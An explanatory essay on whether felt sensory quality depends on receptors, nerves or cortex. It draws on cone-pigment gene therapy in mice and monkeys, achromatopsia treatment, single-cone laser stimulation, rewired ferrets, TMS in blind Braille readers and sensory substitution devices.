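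People who have eaten miraculin can compare the taste of acid with that of sugar, and they call the acid sweet. Acid normally excites sour-sensing cells and not sweet-sensing ones, but after miraculin it excites the sweet-sensing cells too. This is close to a temporary receptor exchange, and the acid takes on the quality associated with the cells it newly excites. The exchange is only partial, because the acid can still excite the sour-sensing cells.

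## Can a new cone pigment add a colour or swap two colours?

A new cone pigment can let an adult monkey distinguish colours it used to confuse with grey, but nobody knows whether the monkey sees a new colour or a different arrangement of the colours it already saw. A swap is even harder to establish. Some men may have been born with two pigments exchanged between cone types, and they would pass every colour test whether or not red looked green to them. The clearest addition to anyone's colour experience so far came without a new pigment, in 2025, when people with normal colour vision saw an unusually strong blue-green as a laser stimulated mainly one type of cone.

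Giving a sweet-sensing cell a bitter receptor makes a mouse treat the bitter substance much like sugar. Changing a cone's pigment has less predictable results, because a cone doesn't signal any colour by itself.

### How cones produce colour

Cones are cells in the retina, the light-sensitive layer at the back of the eye. Most people have three types, each with a different pigment, a molecule that absorbs light. S cones respond best to short wavelengths, M cones to medium ones and L cones to long ones. These ranges of wavelengths overlap, so most lights excite more than one type.

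A light's wavelength affects how likely a cone's pigment is to absorb it. Once the light is absorbed, its wavelength makes no difference to the cone's response, a rule that *Exploiting colour space geometry for visual stimulus design across animals* calls the principle of univariance. A moderate response might therefore come from a dim light that the pigment absorbs well or a bright light that it absorbs poorly. The table gives invented responses to a yellow-green light and a red one.

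| Light | S cone | M cone | L cone |
|---|---|---|---|
| Yellow-green | 0 | 60 | 60 |
| Red | 0 | 20 | 60 |
| Red, three times as bright | 0 | 60 | 180 |

The L cone responds equally to the first two lights, so its signal alone can't distinguish them, but comparing it with the M cone's signal can. The L and M responses are equal for yellow-green and three to one for red, and the ratio for red stays the same when the light gets brighter. Some cells further along the visual pathway compare signals from L and M cones, which separates reds from greens, and others compare signals from S cones with the rest, which separates blues from yellows.

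Only the first two columns of numbers apply to someone with no L cones. The yellow-green light and the brighter red light then produce identical responses, so the person cannot tell them apart, even with practice. People and animals with two working cone types are called dichromats, and those with three are called trichromats.

### Adding a pigment

Mice are dichromats and see red light poorly. In 2007, Gerald Jacobs, Jeremy Nathans and colleagues reported on mice with a human cone pigment. According to Scientific American's *Now You See It*, they replaced the gene for the mouse's medium-wavelength pigment with the gene for the human L pigment. The gene is on the X chromosome. Each cell in a female uses only one of her two X chromosomes, so females with one altered copy had the mouse pigment in some cones and the human pigment in others.

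The experimenters trained the mice to choose the odd one out of three coloured panels. According to Review of Optometry, the altered mice chose correctly 80% of the time with colours that ordinary mice could not tell apart, while ordinary mice guessed and were right a third of the time. Mice had not evolved to compare these two pigments, so an ordinary mouse's visual system must already have been able to use the difference between them.

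But the mice had grown up with the human pigment. In *Gene therapy for red–green colour blindness in adult primates*, Mancuso, Hauswirth and colleagues (2009) tested whether adult monkeys could use a new pigment. All male squirrel monkeys are red–green colour-blind, though some females are trichromats. The team injected a virus carrying the human L-pigment gene beneath the retinas of two adult males that lacked this pigment. Roughly 15–36% of their M cones then made the L pigment as well as the M pigment.

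The monkeys had to find a patch of coloured dots among grey dots on a screen and touch it for a drink of juice. The dots varied in size and brightness, so the monkeys could find the patch only by its colour. Before the injections, they spent more than a year completing three rounds of tests on 16 hues. They always failed to tell two of the hues, a blue-green and a red-violet, from grey, and they didn't improve with practice.

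About 20 weeks after the injections, the monkeys began to succeed with both colours, and the improvement lasted for more than two years. They still needed stronger colours than a trichromatic female did. Their average threshold was 0.08 on a standard scale of colour difference, while hers was less than 0.03. An earlier version of the virus had failed to change the eyes' sensitivity in three other monkeys. One of them took the colour test a year later and had not improved, so surgery and practice alone don't explain the result.

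Mancuso and colleagues tested whether the treatment had only made the monkeys more sensitive to red, without giving them a new kind of comparison. If so, the monkeys would still have been dichromats, but a slightly different blue-green would have looked grey to them. The monkeys could see the neighbouring hues that such an animal might confuse with grey, too. They could also find blue-green dots among red-violet ones, so the two colours no longer looked alike.

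The improvement came at about the time the virus normally becomes highly active. Mancuso and colleagues concluded that the visual system hadn't needed rewiring. But pigment levels rise over many weeks, and the visual system could have gradually adjusted somewhat during that time.

Mancuso and colleagues suggest that an adult brain could use a pigment it had never had because the new signals travelled through the existing blue–yellow channel. Before treatment, this channel compared signals from S cones with those from M cones. Afterwards, some of its cells would still have made that comparison, while others would have compared S cones with cones containing both the M pigment and the new one. A colour that once looked grey might now register as slightly yellow in some places and as neutral in others.

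If so, the monkey might have seen a new hue, or it might have seen a mottled mixture of the blues, yellows and greys it already knew. Either would have let it find the patch and get the juice. *Unsupervised Learning of Cone Spectral Classes from Natural Images*, a 2014 computational paper, points out that better discrimination in these mice and monkeys doesn't prove that their colour perception gained a dimension. Mancuso and colleagues say that nobody can know whether the monkeys had new sensations of red and green.

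An extra pigment doesn't always improve discrimination, either. Some women have four cone pigments because their two X chromosomes carry different versions of the L or M gene. According to *What we can learn from nature to restore human vision*, a 2026 review, most of them don't have four-dimensional colour vision, probably because the cortex doesn't use the extra signal to make a separate comparison. Another likely reason is that the fourth pigment is often very similar to one of the usual three, so comparing their signals adds little information.

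### What red looked like to people who had never seen colour

A colour-blind person given the monkeys' treatment could describe the result, but *Dyschromatopsia*, a 2024 review, found no effective treatment for red–green colour blindness in people. The nearest human evidence comes from achromatopsia, a rare inherited condition in which none of the cones work. People with it see with their rods, the cells that others use in dim light. All rods contain the same pigment, so the brain has no signals from different pigments to compare, and the world appears in shades of grey.

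McKyton, Marks Ohana and colleagues (2023), in *Seeing color following gene augmentation therapy in achromatopsia*, studied three adults and a seven-year-old child who had received a working copy of the faulty gene in one eye. Standard colour tests had found no improvement. But DeMarco, in *Restoring color vision with gene therapy*, recounts that a patient had sent McKyton a photograph of a bedspread with red flowers, said that it looked "glowing" and asked what colour it was. Another patient said that red seemed to be on a different level from the rest of the screen. The adults often said they had no suitable words, but when pressed, they said that red "glows differently, shines, or appears on a different plane", according to ScienceAlert's *People with complete color blindness given their first sight of color*.

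The team designed tests around these descriptions. In one, patients looked for a coloured stripe among stripes of many different greys, so that they couldn't find it by its lightness. All four found the red stripe with the treated eye and none with the untreated eye. One also detected yellow, and another yellow and cyan. In another test, they searched for a red circle among grey ones. People with normal sight notice the red circle at once, however many grey ones surround it, but the patients were slow and took longer as the number of grey circles increased.

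Rods hardly respond to red light, so red things look almost black to people with achromatopsia. Red became lighter for the child, which could explain the "glow". But the three adults judged the lightness of red to be much the same with either eye, so their new cone signals seem to have added something other than lightness.

The patients' new experience may or may not resemble what other people see when they look at a tomato. Someone who has never seen red can't recognise it, so a patient with an ordinary experience of red might still call it a glow. The tests also didn't establish whether the patients could tell one colour from another. With so little colour discrimination, their experience might be closer to a shimmer than to a hue.

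Other trials have had mixed results. In *First-in-Human Gene Therapy Trial of AAV8-hCARp.hCNGB3 in Adults and Children* (2023), colour vision improved in six of 23 participants, with no consistent pattern across the group. *Current clinical applications of AAV-mediated gene therapy* reports that two further trials produced no meaningful improvement in sharpness of vision or sensitivity to bright light.

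Brain scans show that restored cone signals can at least reach the right part of the cortex. *A demonstration of cone function plasticity after gene therapy in achromatopsia* (Farahbakhsh, Anderson and colleagues, 2022) reports scans of four children aged 10 to 15 before and after treatment. The children viewed patterns made from pairs of colours that rods couldn't distinguish, so any response to the patterns had to come from cones. After treatment, two of the children had a new cone-driven map of the visual field in the visual cortex, laid out like the map their rods already produced. The same two became much better at detecting the colour pairs, but only with the treated eye.

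Maimon-Mor, Farahbakhsh and colleagues (2025), in *Neuroplasticity in a human rod-only visual system receiving cone rescuing gene therapy*, found new cone signals in the cortex of most of the seven patients, who were treated between the ages of 8 and 16. Two of them took detailed colour tests, and they differed in both their results and their descriptions of what they saw. A cone signal in the visual cortex therefore doesn't guarantee any particular colour experience, though the two patients' retinas may also have responded differently to the treatment.

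### Stimulating chosen cones

Another way to study colour is to leave the pigments alone and choose which cones to excite. *It's not easy seeing green* describes how earlier experimenters flashed cone-sized spots of single-wavelength light at the retina. The spots changed in hue from place to place, but the experimenters couldn't tell which type of cone they had hit.

In 2016, Ramkumar Sabesan and colleagues mapped the type of each cone, then flashed light on one cone at a time. Volunteers called many of the flashes white. When they saw a colour, it was mostly red for L cones and green for M cones. The same cone tended to produce the same answer for months, so the differences between cones weren't just guesswork. Pigment alone therefore doesn't determine the sensation, since one L cone can produce white and another red. The difference presumably comes from the cones' neighbours or connections.

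A flash that hits only one cone can still produce a colour, even though colour depends on comparison, because the surrounding cones it misses are part of the comparison. *Spatial summation of individual cones in human color vision* describes the brain as inferring which light most probably caused the whole pattern of activity. The pattern theorist's reply about single touch fibres is that one active fibre among thousands of inactive ones is also a pattern, and this reply is much stronger for cones.

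Fong, Doyle and colleagues (2025), in *Novel color via stimulation of individual photoreceptors at population scale*, used the same approach on thousands of cones to produce a pattern of cone activity that never occurs in nature. M cones respond to a range of wavelengths that lies between those of the S and L cones and overlaps both, so any natural light that excites M cones also excites other cones. The team mapped the types of 1,000 to 2,000 cones in each of five people. They tracked the eye's movements with infrared light and fired about 100,000 tiny doses of laser light a second, aiming only at the M cones.

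The volunteers saw a square, about as wide as a little finger at arm's length, in a blue-green more saturated (further from grey) than any they had seen. Fong and colleagues named the colour "olo". To test whether it lay outside the normal range, they asked the volunteers to match it with light of a single wavelength, which gives the most saturated colours people can ordinarily see. Every volunteer had to add white light to olo before the two looked the same.

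When the experimenters aimed each dose two cones away from its target, the square took on the laser's ordinary colour. A single green laser also produced both a red line and its olo background. Volunteers could identify the line's angle when the aim was accurate, but could only guess when the aim was spoiled. The same laser could make a square look orange, yellow, green or blue-green, depending on which cones it hit, so the felt colour followed the pattern of cone activity and not the wavelength.

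Fong and colleagues estimate that two-thirds of the light absorbed by cones went to neighbours of the targeted cones, so perfect aim might produce an even stronger colour. Three of the five volunteers were co-authors who knew the purpose of the experiment, though not which condition they were seeing.

Olo is a new quale in the sense that no ordinary light produces the experience. But the volunteers called it "teal", "green" or "blue-greenish", which suggests an extreme version of a familiar hue. It extends the existing range of colours without adding a new kind of difference between them, whereas a dichromat who began to see red and green would gain one.

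Fong and colleagues point out that their equipment could imitate a new pigment by stimulating some of a colour-blind person's M cones as if they contained the L pigment. This would create roughly the signals that the treated monkeys received. The person could then say whether a patch that used to look grey now had a new hue or only looked like a mixture of blue and yellow specks.

### Exchanging the M and L pigments

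The philosopher Martine Nida-Rümelin (1996), in *Pseudonormal vision*, argues that some people may already have their colours swapped. According to *A simpler primate brain*, the human genes for the L and M pigments lie next to each other on the X chromosome, and a nearby control region determines which one a cone uses. In one theory, people with one form of red–green colour blindness have the L pigment in their M cones, and people with the other form have the M pigment in their L cones. A man who inherited both changes would still have all three pigments, but with L and M swapped. A 1974 estimate put the frequency at about 14 in 10,000 men.

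The red light from the earlier example produces a response of 60 in a cone with the L pigment and 20 in a cone with the M pigment.

| Arrangement | Response of L cones to red light | Response of M cones to red light | L minus M |
|---|---|---|---|
| Usual | 60 | 20 | +40 |
| Pigments exchanged | 20 | 60 | −40 |

If a positive difference normally looks reddish and a negative one greenish, a ripe tomato should look green to the man with exchanged pigments. He would still pass every colour test, because his eyes contain the same pigments as anyone else's and he can distinguish any two lights that other people can. He would also use the word "red" correctly, because he would have learned it from people pointing at tomatoes.

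The swap might not be exact. Deep red light hardly excites the M pigment, so it would excite this man's M cones and very little else. Fong and colleagues were trying to produce the same pattern when their subjects saw olo. If his brain interpreted it as theirs did, a red traffic light might look like an extreme blue-green, unless a lifetime of such signals had changed how his brain responded to them.

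All this assumes that something other than the pigment makes a cone an L cone. Other cells would have to recognise it by that feature and connect to it accordingly, even though it responded to light like an M cone. Its connections would also have to keep producing the same felt quality throughout life. If the L pigment is what makes a cone an L cone, any cone that receives the pigment becomes one, and the man's colour vision is ordinary.

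Evidence from mice and monkeys makes the assumption doubtful. The altered female mice had cones that differed only in which X chromosome they used, yet the mice could exploit the difference. Trichromatic female squirrel monkeys get their M and L cones in the same way, so neither animal can need a separate kind of cell for each pigment.

The visual system might instead learn a cone's type from its activity. As people look around, two neighbouring cones with the same pigment respond more similarly than two with different pigments. *Unsupervised Learning of Cone Spectral Classes from Natural Images* found that these correlations are enough to work out how many cone types there are and which cones belong to each. The M pigment's range is also closer to the S pigment's than the L pigment's is, so activity could in principle show which group was M and which was L. A brain that used this information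 would treat the exchanged cones according to their pigments, and tomatoes would look red.

The computation shows only that the information is available. A real visual system might not use it, or might use it to sort cones into groups while something fixed before birth determines which group produces red. Evidence that circuits learn cone types would therefore weaken the case for swapped colours but not refute it.

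Nida-Rümelin holds that a philosophical theory faces a serious objection if it rules out a hypothesis that colour scientists take seriously, so her argument doesn't require anyone to have the condition. Some theories do rule out two people who behave identically but see opposite colours. The general argument from inverted qualia doesn't depend on cones. The philosopher Peter Ross (1999) notes in *Color Science and Spectrum Inversion* that her claim depends on vision scientists describing these men as having inverted colours. But genetics supports the exchange of pigments much better than the reversal of sensations, which also depends on the wiring. Ross also points out that it isn't known whether anyone has even the exchanged pigments.

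Researchers could test the wiring assumption in these men's mothers, if such men exist. A woman could carry exchanged pigments on one X chromosome and the usual arrangement on the other, and each of her cones would use only one of the two chromosomes. If her visual system recognised L cones by something besides their pigment, about half of her L cones would contain the M pigment, and about half of her M cones would contain the L pigment. Both groups would give an average response of 40 to the red light, and she would have trouble telling red from green. If she saw colours normally, there would be much less reason to think her son saw them reversed.

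## What is felt when one sense's signals reach another sense's cortex?

Ferrets whose visual signals have been surgically rerouted to the auditory cortex respond to a light as a light rather than a sound. Some people who went blind early in life feel tingling on the tongue or fingers when a magnetic pulse stimulates their visual cortex. In both cases, the cortex seems to have taken on the kind of sensation typical of its new input. But people who lose their sight as adults can still see flashes when electrodes stimulate their visual cortex, so an adult's cortex seems to keep its old kind of sensation. The evidence for a change in felt quality is limited, because the ferrets could choose only between two spouts and the magnetic pulses may have acted through the brain's touch areas.

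A new pigment changes which light excites a cone but not where the cone's signals go. Rerouting the eye's signals to the auditory cortex does change their destination, without altering the eye. It is the version of James's splice that can show whether the nerve or the cortex determines the felt quality. The animal would see the light if the nerve does, and hear it if the cortex does.

### Leading the eye's fibres to the auditory cortex

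Signals from the retina normally pass through a relay in the thalamus to the primary visual cortex, or V1, at the back of the head. Signals from the ears pass through a neighbouring relay to the primary auditory cortex, or A1. Many retinal fibres also end in the superior colliculus, in the midbrain.

Desgent and Ptito (2012), in *Cortical GABAergic Interneurons in Cross-Modal Plasticity following Early Blindness*, credit Schneider with first rerouting retinal fibres, in newborn hamsters. Mriganka Sur's group at MIT adapted the method to ferrets. They operated one day after birth, when fibres from the thalamus have not yet grown into the layers of the cortex. They destroyed the superior colliculus, which is one of the retinal fibres' targets, and cut off the auditory relay from the ears. The retinal fibres then grew into the auditory relay. The surgeons left the connection from that relay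 to the primary auditory cortex (A1) intact, so A1 developed with its usual input pathway carrying signals from the eyes.

Sharma, Angelucci and Sur (2000), in *Induction of visual orientation modules in auditory cortex*, examined what had formed by adulthood. In V1, many cells respond best to lines at a particular angle. Cells that prefer the same angle lie together in patches, and the patches for different angles meet at points called pinwheels. The team showed ferrets stripes at various angles and photographed the small changes in reflected light that accompany activity in the cortex. They also injected a tracer to map the sideways connections between cells.

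| | Normal auditory cortex | Rewired auditory cortex | Normal visual cortex |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pinwheels per square millimetre | No measurable response to the stripes | 1.1 | 4.5 |
| Clusters of cells connected to one injected spot | 4 | 12 | 12 |
| Average size of these clusters | Largest | Intermediate | Smallest |
| Regularity of their spacing | Lowest | Intermediate | Highest |

Single cells in the rewired cortex were as selective for angle as cells in V1, although the map they formed was coarser and less regular. Signals from the eyes had evidently changed the auditory cortex's own circuits, as James thought a nerve's habitual current might. The differences from V1 could mean that the auditory cortex can only partly develop V1's organization, or they could result from the unusual input, most of which came from a class of retinal cells that are not the main source of V1's signals.

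The auditory cortex also kept some of its responses to sound. *The Impact of Ecological Niche on Adaptive Flexibility of Sensory Circuitry* (Pallas, 2017) reports that rewired A1 contained cells that responded to light, to sound or to both. Its normal map of sound frequencies had almost disappeared, and the cells that still responded to sound needed louder sounds and distinguished frequencies less sharply. Pallas suggests that a two-dimensional map of space and a one-dimensional map of pitch interfere with each other when they share cortex. A cell that responds to both light and sound can't by itself indicate which one occurred, as with a taste fibre that responds to two tastes.

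### Which spout does the ferret choose?

In 2000, Laurie von Melchner, Sarah Pallas and Sur reported the experiment that tested how ferrets interpret these signals. They rewired only one hemisphere. Each hemisphere mainly handles the opposite half of the visual field, so the animals had ordinary vision on one side and the rewired pathway on the other.

The experimenters trained the ferrets with sounds and with lights that only the normal hemisphere would process. One spout gave a reward after a light, and another after a sound. Once the ferrets had learned this, the experimenters presented lights to the rewired hemisphere. The ferrets went to the light spout, whereas they should have gone to the sound spout if activity in the auditory cortex always meant a sound to them.

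This result alone was ambiguous because the rewired hemisphere still had a visual relay in its thalamus, and its visual cortex might have recognised the light. The experimenters therefore destroyed that relay. *Against cortical reorganisation* reproduces one ferret's scores, which did not change significantly after this operation. When the experimenters then destroyed the rewired auditory cortex, the ferret mostly failed to respond to lights shown to that hemisphere, as if blind to them, but it still responded correctly to sounds, presumably with its normal hemisphere.

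Hurley and Noë note that anatomical tracing in rewired ferrets found no unusual connections from auditory to visual cortex, which makes it less likely that signals leaked from the auditory cortex into visual areas. In further support, Desgent and Ptito report that hamsters rewired at birth learned visual tasks as well as normal animals despite having no visual cortex, and lost the ability when their auditory cortex was gone too.

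### What the choice leaves open

The spout test is better evidence of whether a ferret sees or hears a light than a test of whether it notices the light. The ferret had to group the new signal with either lights or sounds, both of which it had learned about through its normal hemisphere. A ferret that heard the light as a click or a hum would have had a reason to choose the spout for sounds.

But the ferret could choose only between light and sound. If the signal felt like neither, the ferret still had to pick a spout, and it might have picked the one for light because the signal began, or changed when the eyes moved, more as a light signal would. The ferrets had also grown up with both halves of the visual field. Whenever an object crossed from one half to the other, activity shifted between the normal visual cortex and the rewired hemisphere. A ferret could have learned that both kinds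 of activity came from the same object even if they felt different.

Experimenters could improve the test by adding a third spout and training ferrets to use it for any stimulus that was neither a light nor a sound, such as a puff of air or a vibrating floor. They could then present a light to the rewired hemisphere. Choosing the light spout would mean more if the ferret could also reject both light and sound. Even that result would not settle the doubt about felt quality that the philosopher Ned Block has raised.

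According to an account of the experiment from Georgia State University, where Pallas later worked, the "perceptual assignments of cortical regions can be switched between modalities". This is a fair summary of the ferrets' choices if "perceptual assignment" means how an animal classifies a signal, but a much bigger claim if it means what the signal feels like.

One experiment in mice seems at first to support the opposite conclusion. Mice learn quickly that a sound predicts an electric shock, often after a single pairing, but need many more pairings to learn the same thing about a light. MIT News' *Adult brain shows more plasticity than previously believed* describes a 2004 experiment in which mice with rewired visual pathways learned about the light faster than ordinary mice. According to the article, this happened because the light's signals went from the auditory thalamus to the amygdala,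 which is involved in learned fear, "as if it was a sound".

This does not show that the mice heard the light. The faster learning came from a route between the thalamus and the amygdala, so we can infer little from it about the auditory cortex, and a mouse could learn to fear a light quickly while still seeing it as a light. But it does make the ferret results harder to interpret, because if rerouted signals can work like light in one task and like sound in another, an animal's performance in either task is uncertain evidence of what it experiences.

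### Braille and the visual cortex

Blind people can describe what they feel. Brain scans in the 1990s showed that the visual cortex of people blind from early in life becomes active when they read Braille, whereas in sighted people it becomes less active during touch tasks. Activity alone doesn't show that the area contributes to reading, so researchers tried disrupting it.

In transcranial magnetic stimulation (TMS), a coil held against the head delivers a brief magnetic pulse that produces an electric current in the cortex below. In 1997, Leonardo Cohen and colleagues applied pulses to the back of the head while blind people read Braille. The readers made twice as many errors as when the coil fired into the air. Some reported missing dots, extra dots or dots that made no sense. Stimulating the same region in sighted people had no effect on touch, although it is known to disrupt their vision.

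Hurley and Noë consider this their clearest case of deference. They think it removes the doubt that remains about the ferrets, because the readers said their sense of touch changed when their visual cortex was disturbed.

That seems too confident. The readers' fingers were on the page throughout, so signals were still reaching S1 by the normal route, and the pulses may only have disrupted how the brain interpreted them. Someone who can't identify a letter might well say that dots are missing. Reports of extra dots are more suggestive, but they could also be wrong guesses about an unclear pattern. A later experiment found that TMS over the visual cortex impaired blind people's handling of word meanings, and Makin and Krakauer point out that the Braille errors may therefore not have been sensory.

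They are also suspicious of the size of the effect. Pulses over the visual cortex disrupted reading more than pulses over the hand's own area, which is odd if the visual cortex was only helping S1. The hand area might have been harder to hit, but the comparison makes it difficult to say what the pulses over the visual cortex were disturbing.

### Tingling on the tongue and fingers

A sensation felt when nothing is touching the skin would be stronger evidence. Ron Kupers, Maurice Ptito and colleagues looked for one in 2006, using a device that converts a camera's image into patterns of electrical pulses on the tongue. O'Regan describes how blind volunteers learned to use it to distinguish the orientation, shape or movement of objects. When the experimenters then applied TMS to the visual cortex, some people who had been blind from an early age felt tingling on the tongue. In 2008, Ptito and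 colleagues reported similar sensations in the fingers of some blind Braille readers. Sighted volunteers saw flashes of light instead.

Each group felt the tingling in the part of the body they had used in place of their eyes, the tongue for the display and the fingers for Braille. The volunteers were therefore unlikely to be simply describing the tap of the coil on the scalp. They were also unlikely to be having a visual experience they had no words for, as people with achromatopsia perhaps were when they called red a "glow", because an unfamiliar flicker would not obviously seem to be on the tongue.

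However, only some of the blind volunteers felt touch. A pulse can miss the relevant patch of cortex or be too weak to produce a sensation, so the null results do not refute the finding, but they make it unsafe to conclude that the visual cortex produces feelings of touch in blind people generally.

The more serious difficulty is that TMS also affects areas connected to the one beneath the coil. Suppose that years of Braille reading had strengthened connections between the visual cortex and the finger area of the touch cortex, S1. A pulse to the visual cortex could then excite S1, and S1 could produce the tingling just as it does when an electrode stimulates it directly. The visual cortex would then have become a new route for activating S1 without acquiring a new felt quality.

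| | Visual cortex produces the tingling | S1 produces the tingling |
|---|---|---|
| What the pulse does | Excites the visual cortex | Excites the visual cortex, which excites S1 |
| What the person feels | Tingling on the tongue or fingers | Tingling on the tongue or fingers |
| If S1 is silent when the pulse arrives | The tingling should remain | The tingling should disappear |
| Type of case | Deference in the visual cortex | Dominance in S1 |

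Experimenters answered a similar question in monkeys by silencing the chin area of the cortex with an anaesthetic. They would not do this to human volunteers, but a series of magnetic pulses can temporarily make a cortical area less responsive. If the tingling persisted after pulses to S1's tongue area, the case for deference would be much stronger. However, the tingling might still involve other touch areas, and the pulses might weaken S1 without silencing it.

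### Does it matter when a person goes blind?

In 1968, the physiologist Giles Brindley and the neurosurgeon Walpole Lewin described a woman who had gone blind as an adult and had electrodes implanted over her visual cortex. Stimulating the electrodes made her see points of light, called phosphenes. Attempts to restore sight with brain implants depend on phosphenes.

This resembles the result from people with spinal injuries who felt touches in a numb hand when an electrode stimulated the hand area of the cortex. In both cases, cortex that has lost its normal input can still produce its old kind of sensation. Neither result quite tests dominance in Hurley and Noë's sense, because an electrode is not another sense organ. In such a test, touch or hearing would have to activate a late-blind person's visual cortex, and the person would have to say whether they experienced anything visual.

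In 1999, Carrie Armel and V. S. Ramachandran described a man who had gone blind from retinitis pigmentosa, an inherited retinal disease, and afterwards had visual sensations when something touched his hand. If touch signals were driving his visual cortex, they produced the feeling typical of that cortex as well as the one typical of the skin. A single case can't show how common this is, and nobody traced the route his signals took.

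Hurley and Noë consider the explanation that these differences depend on timing, with the feeling matching the new input if the change comes early in life (deference) and staying the one that cortex normally produces if it comes late (dominance). On this view, the links between cortical activity and feeling are not yet fixed in a young brain. The ferrets and the early-blind volunteers fit the prediction for early changes, and late-blind people who see phosphenes fit the prediction for late ones. Nerve repairs in newborns suggest that timing also affects where a sensation is felt.

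Hurley and Noë doubt that timing is the whole explanation. Some people born without an arm feel a phantom arm, which suggests that a felt location can exist without ever having had its normal input. Hurley and Noë also ask why early changes should produce deference, since a rule about timing would describe the pattern without explaining it.

Even an early change need not be permanent. Surgeons have removed dense cataracts from children as old as 12 who were born with them. The children could make out some things immediately and were susceptible to the Ponzo illusion, in which converging lines make one of two equal bars look longer. Makin and Krakauer argue that vision should not return so readily if touch or hearing had taken over the visual cortex. Some light may have passed through the cataracts, so the children's visual cortex was perhaps never entirely deprived of visual input. Still,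 the result is a reason not to assume that a blind child's visual cortex loses its capacity for vision as it becomes responsive to Braille.

Some of the difference between early-blind and late-blind people's reports could come from their experience, as well as from the cortex's age when blindness began. People blind from birth have usually read Braille for longer. They also have no memory of a flash to compare with a new sensation, so they may ignore a faint flash that a late-blind person would recognise.

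### Colours that come with words

In synaesthesia, a stimulus regularly produces an additional sensation that most people don't have. Someone with one form might hear the word "Wednesday" and also see yellow. Hurley and Noë suggest that this could be dominance between two senses, in which signals started by a sound reach an area that normally produces experiences of colour, and the person experiences colour as well as the sound.

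Two findings indicate that such colours are more than figures of speech. Ramachandran showed people a display of 2s and 5s, drawn as mirror images of each other, in which one of the two digits formed a shape. Most people had trouble finding the shape, but it stood out for synaesthetes who saw the two digits in different colours. In 2002, Julia Nunn and colleagues scanned people who saw colours when they heard words. Spoken words activated an area of visual cortex associated with colour in these people but not in others.

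The scans show that the colour area is active but not how the signals get there. Synaesthetes might have extra nerve fibres between the word and colour areas. They might instead have the same fibres as everyone else but less inhibition of the signals, much as touch signals can reach the pain pathway when inhibition in the spinal cord weakens. The signals may also go through the hearing and language areas first.

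Either kind of wiring would be compatible with dominance, but synaesthesia is a poor match for the ferret case. The colour area's normal input from the eyes continues throughout life instead of being replaced, and ordinary seeing could keep the area's activity associated with colour. The trigger is also often the identity of a word or digit, which the brain has to work out before any colour can follow. Synaesthesia therefore suggests that an area can keep its felt quality when an extra source activates it, but it doesn't show what would happen if that source were the only one.

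### New abilities or old ones?

Makin and Krakauer also argue against reorganisation between senses. They accept that sounds and touches can activate a blind person's visual cortex, but think that such areas are using capacities they already had. The best examples come from areas beyond V1. One area that responds to pictures of bodies in sighted people also responds to the feel of a hand-shaped object, in both blind and sighted people. When sighted volunteers learned to read Braille by touch, they activated an area known for recognising printed words. Such areas may always have dealt with bodies or words, whichever sense supplied the information.

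Deaf cats provide a more direct test, because experimenters can temporarily switch off a small area of a cat's cortex by cooling it. One part of the auditory cortex normally helps a cat locate sounds. In three cats deafened soon after birth, cooling this area on one side of the brain almost abolished their ability to locate lights on the opposite side. The same cooling did not affect vision in cats that could hear. In the deaf cats, the area still helped to locate things, but by sight instead of sound. Cooling A1 did not affect the deaf cats' vision.

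The rewired ferrets are harder to explain this way, because their auditory cortex developed a map of angles like the one in V1. Makin and Krakauer reply that the ferrets only had to detect a light, which does not require such a map. They also cite the Sur group's own suggestion that the primary areas for different senses perform similar operations on whatever input they receive. If so, A1 might have handled the eye's signals with a general-purpose circuit, and nobody knows whether a very different area, such as the prefrontal cortex, could have done the same.

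Several findings support their view that the input is often less new than it seems. Bizley and King (2009), in *Visual influences on ferret auditory cortex*, report that 15–20% of cells in the primary auditory areas of normal ferrets are already sensitive to visual stimuli, as are around half or more in higher auditory areas. Sharma's team saw no response to stripes in A1 of two normal ferrets. However, many of the visual inputs to auditory cortex only modify a cell's response to sound, so photographs of the cortex could easily miss them.

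Other results fit the argument less well. Von Melchner's ferrets could use the rewired pathway to tell coarse stripes from fine ones, though less sharply than with normal vision. This takes more than detecting a light, but it doesn't require a map of angles. Primary areas also don't always resist change. Meredith and Allman (2012), in *Early Hearing-Impairment Results in Crossmodal Reorganization of Ferret Core Auditory Cortex*, recorded from 132 cells in three ferrets that had lost much of their hearing when young. Touch activated 72% of the cells, compared with 1% in hearing ferrets. A tracer labelled essentially the same connections in both groups, so the touch signals may have joined the auditory pathway before it reached the cortex.

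New connections can also grow after early blindness. Desgent and Ptito report that in hamsters whose eyes were removed at birth, fibres from an auditory area of the midbrain grew into the visual thalamus, and 63% of cells in V1 responded to sound. This is hard to describe as merely strengthening an existing input. But the finding meets only the first of Makin and Krakauer's requirements, because it doesn't show that V1 processed the sounds in a new way or that the hamsters used the result. The same is true of the touch responses in the hearing-impaired ferrets.

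An area that has gained a new ability may not have acquired a new felt quality. Cooling a visual area abolished the ability to locate lights in both deaf and hearing cats, so the deaf cats needed their visual cortex as well as the auditory area. The auditory area could therefore have contributed the light's position while visual areas made the experience visual, without any area changing its felt quality. This explanation fits the ferrets less well, because they still chose the light spout after losing the visual relay on the rewired side.

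## Can a change in use alone alter what a sensation is like?

Changing how people use a sense can alter where a sensation seems to come from, sometimes within minutes. There is much less evidence that it can alter the felt quality, for instance by turning touch into sight. Blind people who felt a camera's image as vibrations on their backs came to describe objects in front of them, but these descriptions don't establish that the experience was like seeing. People who wear goggles that swap left and right learn to get around, but researchers disagree about whether the world ever looks the right way round to them again.

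These devices and goggles change only how the input varies when the person moves. They leave every nerve in place, unlike the surgery that gave the rewired ferrets a new route from the eye to the cortex. If changing how the input varies could by itself alter a felt quality, neither the nerve nor the cortex it reaches would fully explain what a sensation is like.

### A camera that vibrates on the back

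In the 1960s, Paul Bach-y-Rita and colleagues in San Francisco built a system that turned a television picture into a pattern on the skin. *Seeing with the skin* (White, Saunders and colleagues, 1970) describes the system. The user sat in a dental chair with 400 small vibrators in its back, arranged in a square about 25 cm across. Each vibrator buzzed when its part of the camera's picture was bright. The camera stood on a tripod, and the user could aim it by turning two wheels and zoom in.

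The team tested 30 blind people, 25 of them blind from birth, and more than 50 sighted people, who wore blindfolds. Seven of those blind from birth practised for over 40 hours each. At first they sometimes needed 15 minutes to identify an object such as a telephone, but by the fifth time it was presented they often took less than 10 seconds. They could also describe how objects were arranged on a table, even when one partly hid another. Some users ducked when a sudden turn of the zoom lever made the pattern on their backs expand.

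Users described feelings on their backs when the camera was still, but objects in front of them when they moved it themselves. This is a large change in felt location, since the sensation seemed to leave the body altogether. But White and colleagues don't say how many people reported it, and an object can seem to be across the room without the experience seeming visual.

### Why moving the camera matters

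White and colleagues suggested that people attribute a sensation to a stable outside world when it shifts exactly in step with how they move the sensor. Hurley and Noë consider control of the camera essential, and say that users who keep it still, or let someone else move it, continue to feel only touch.

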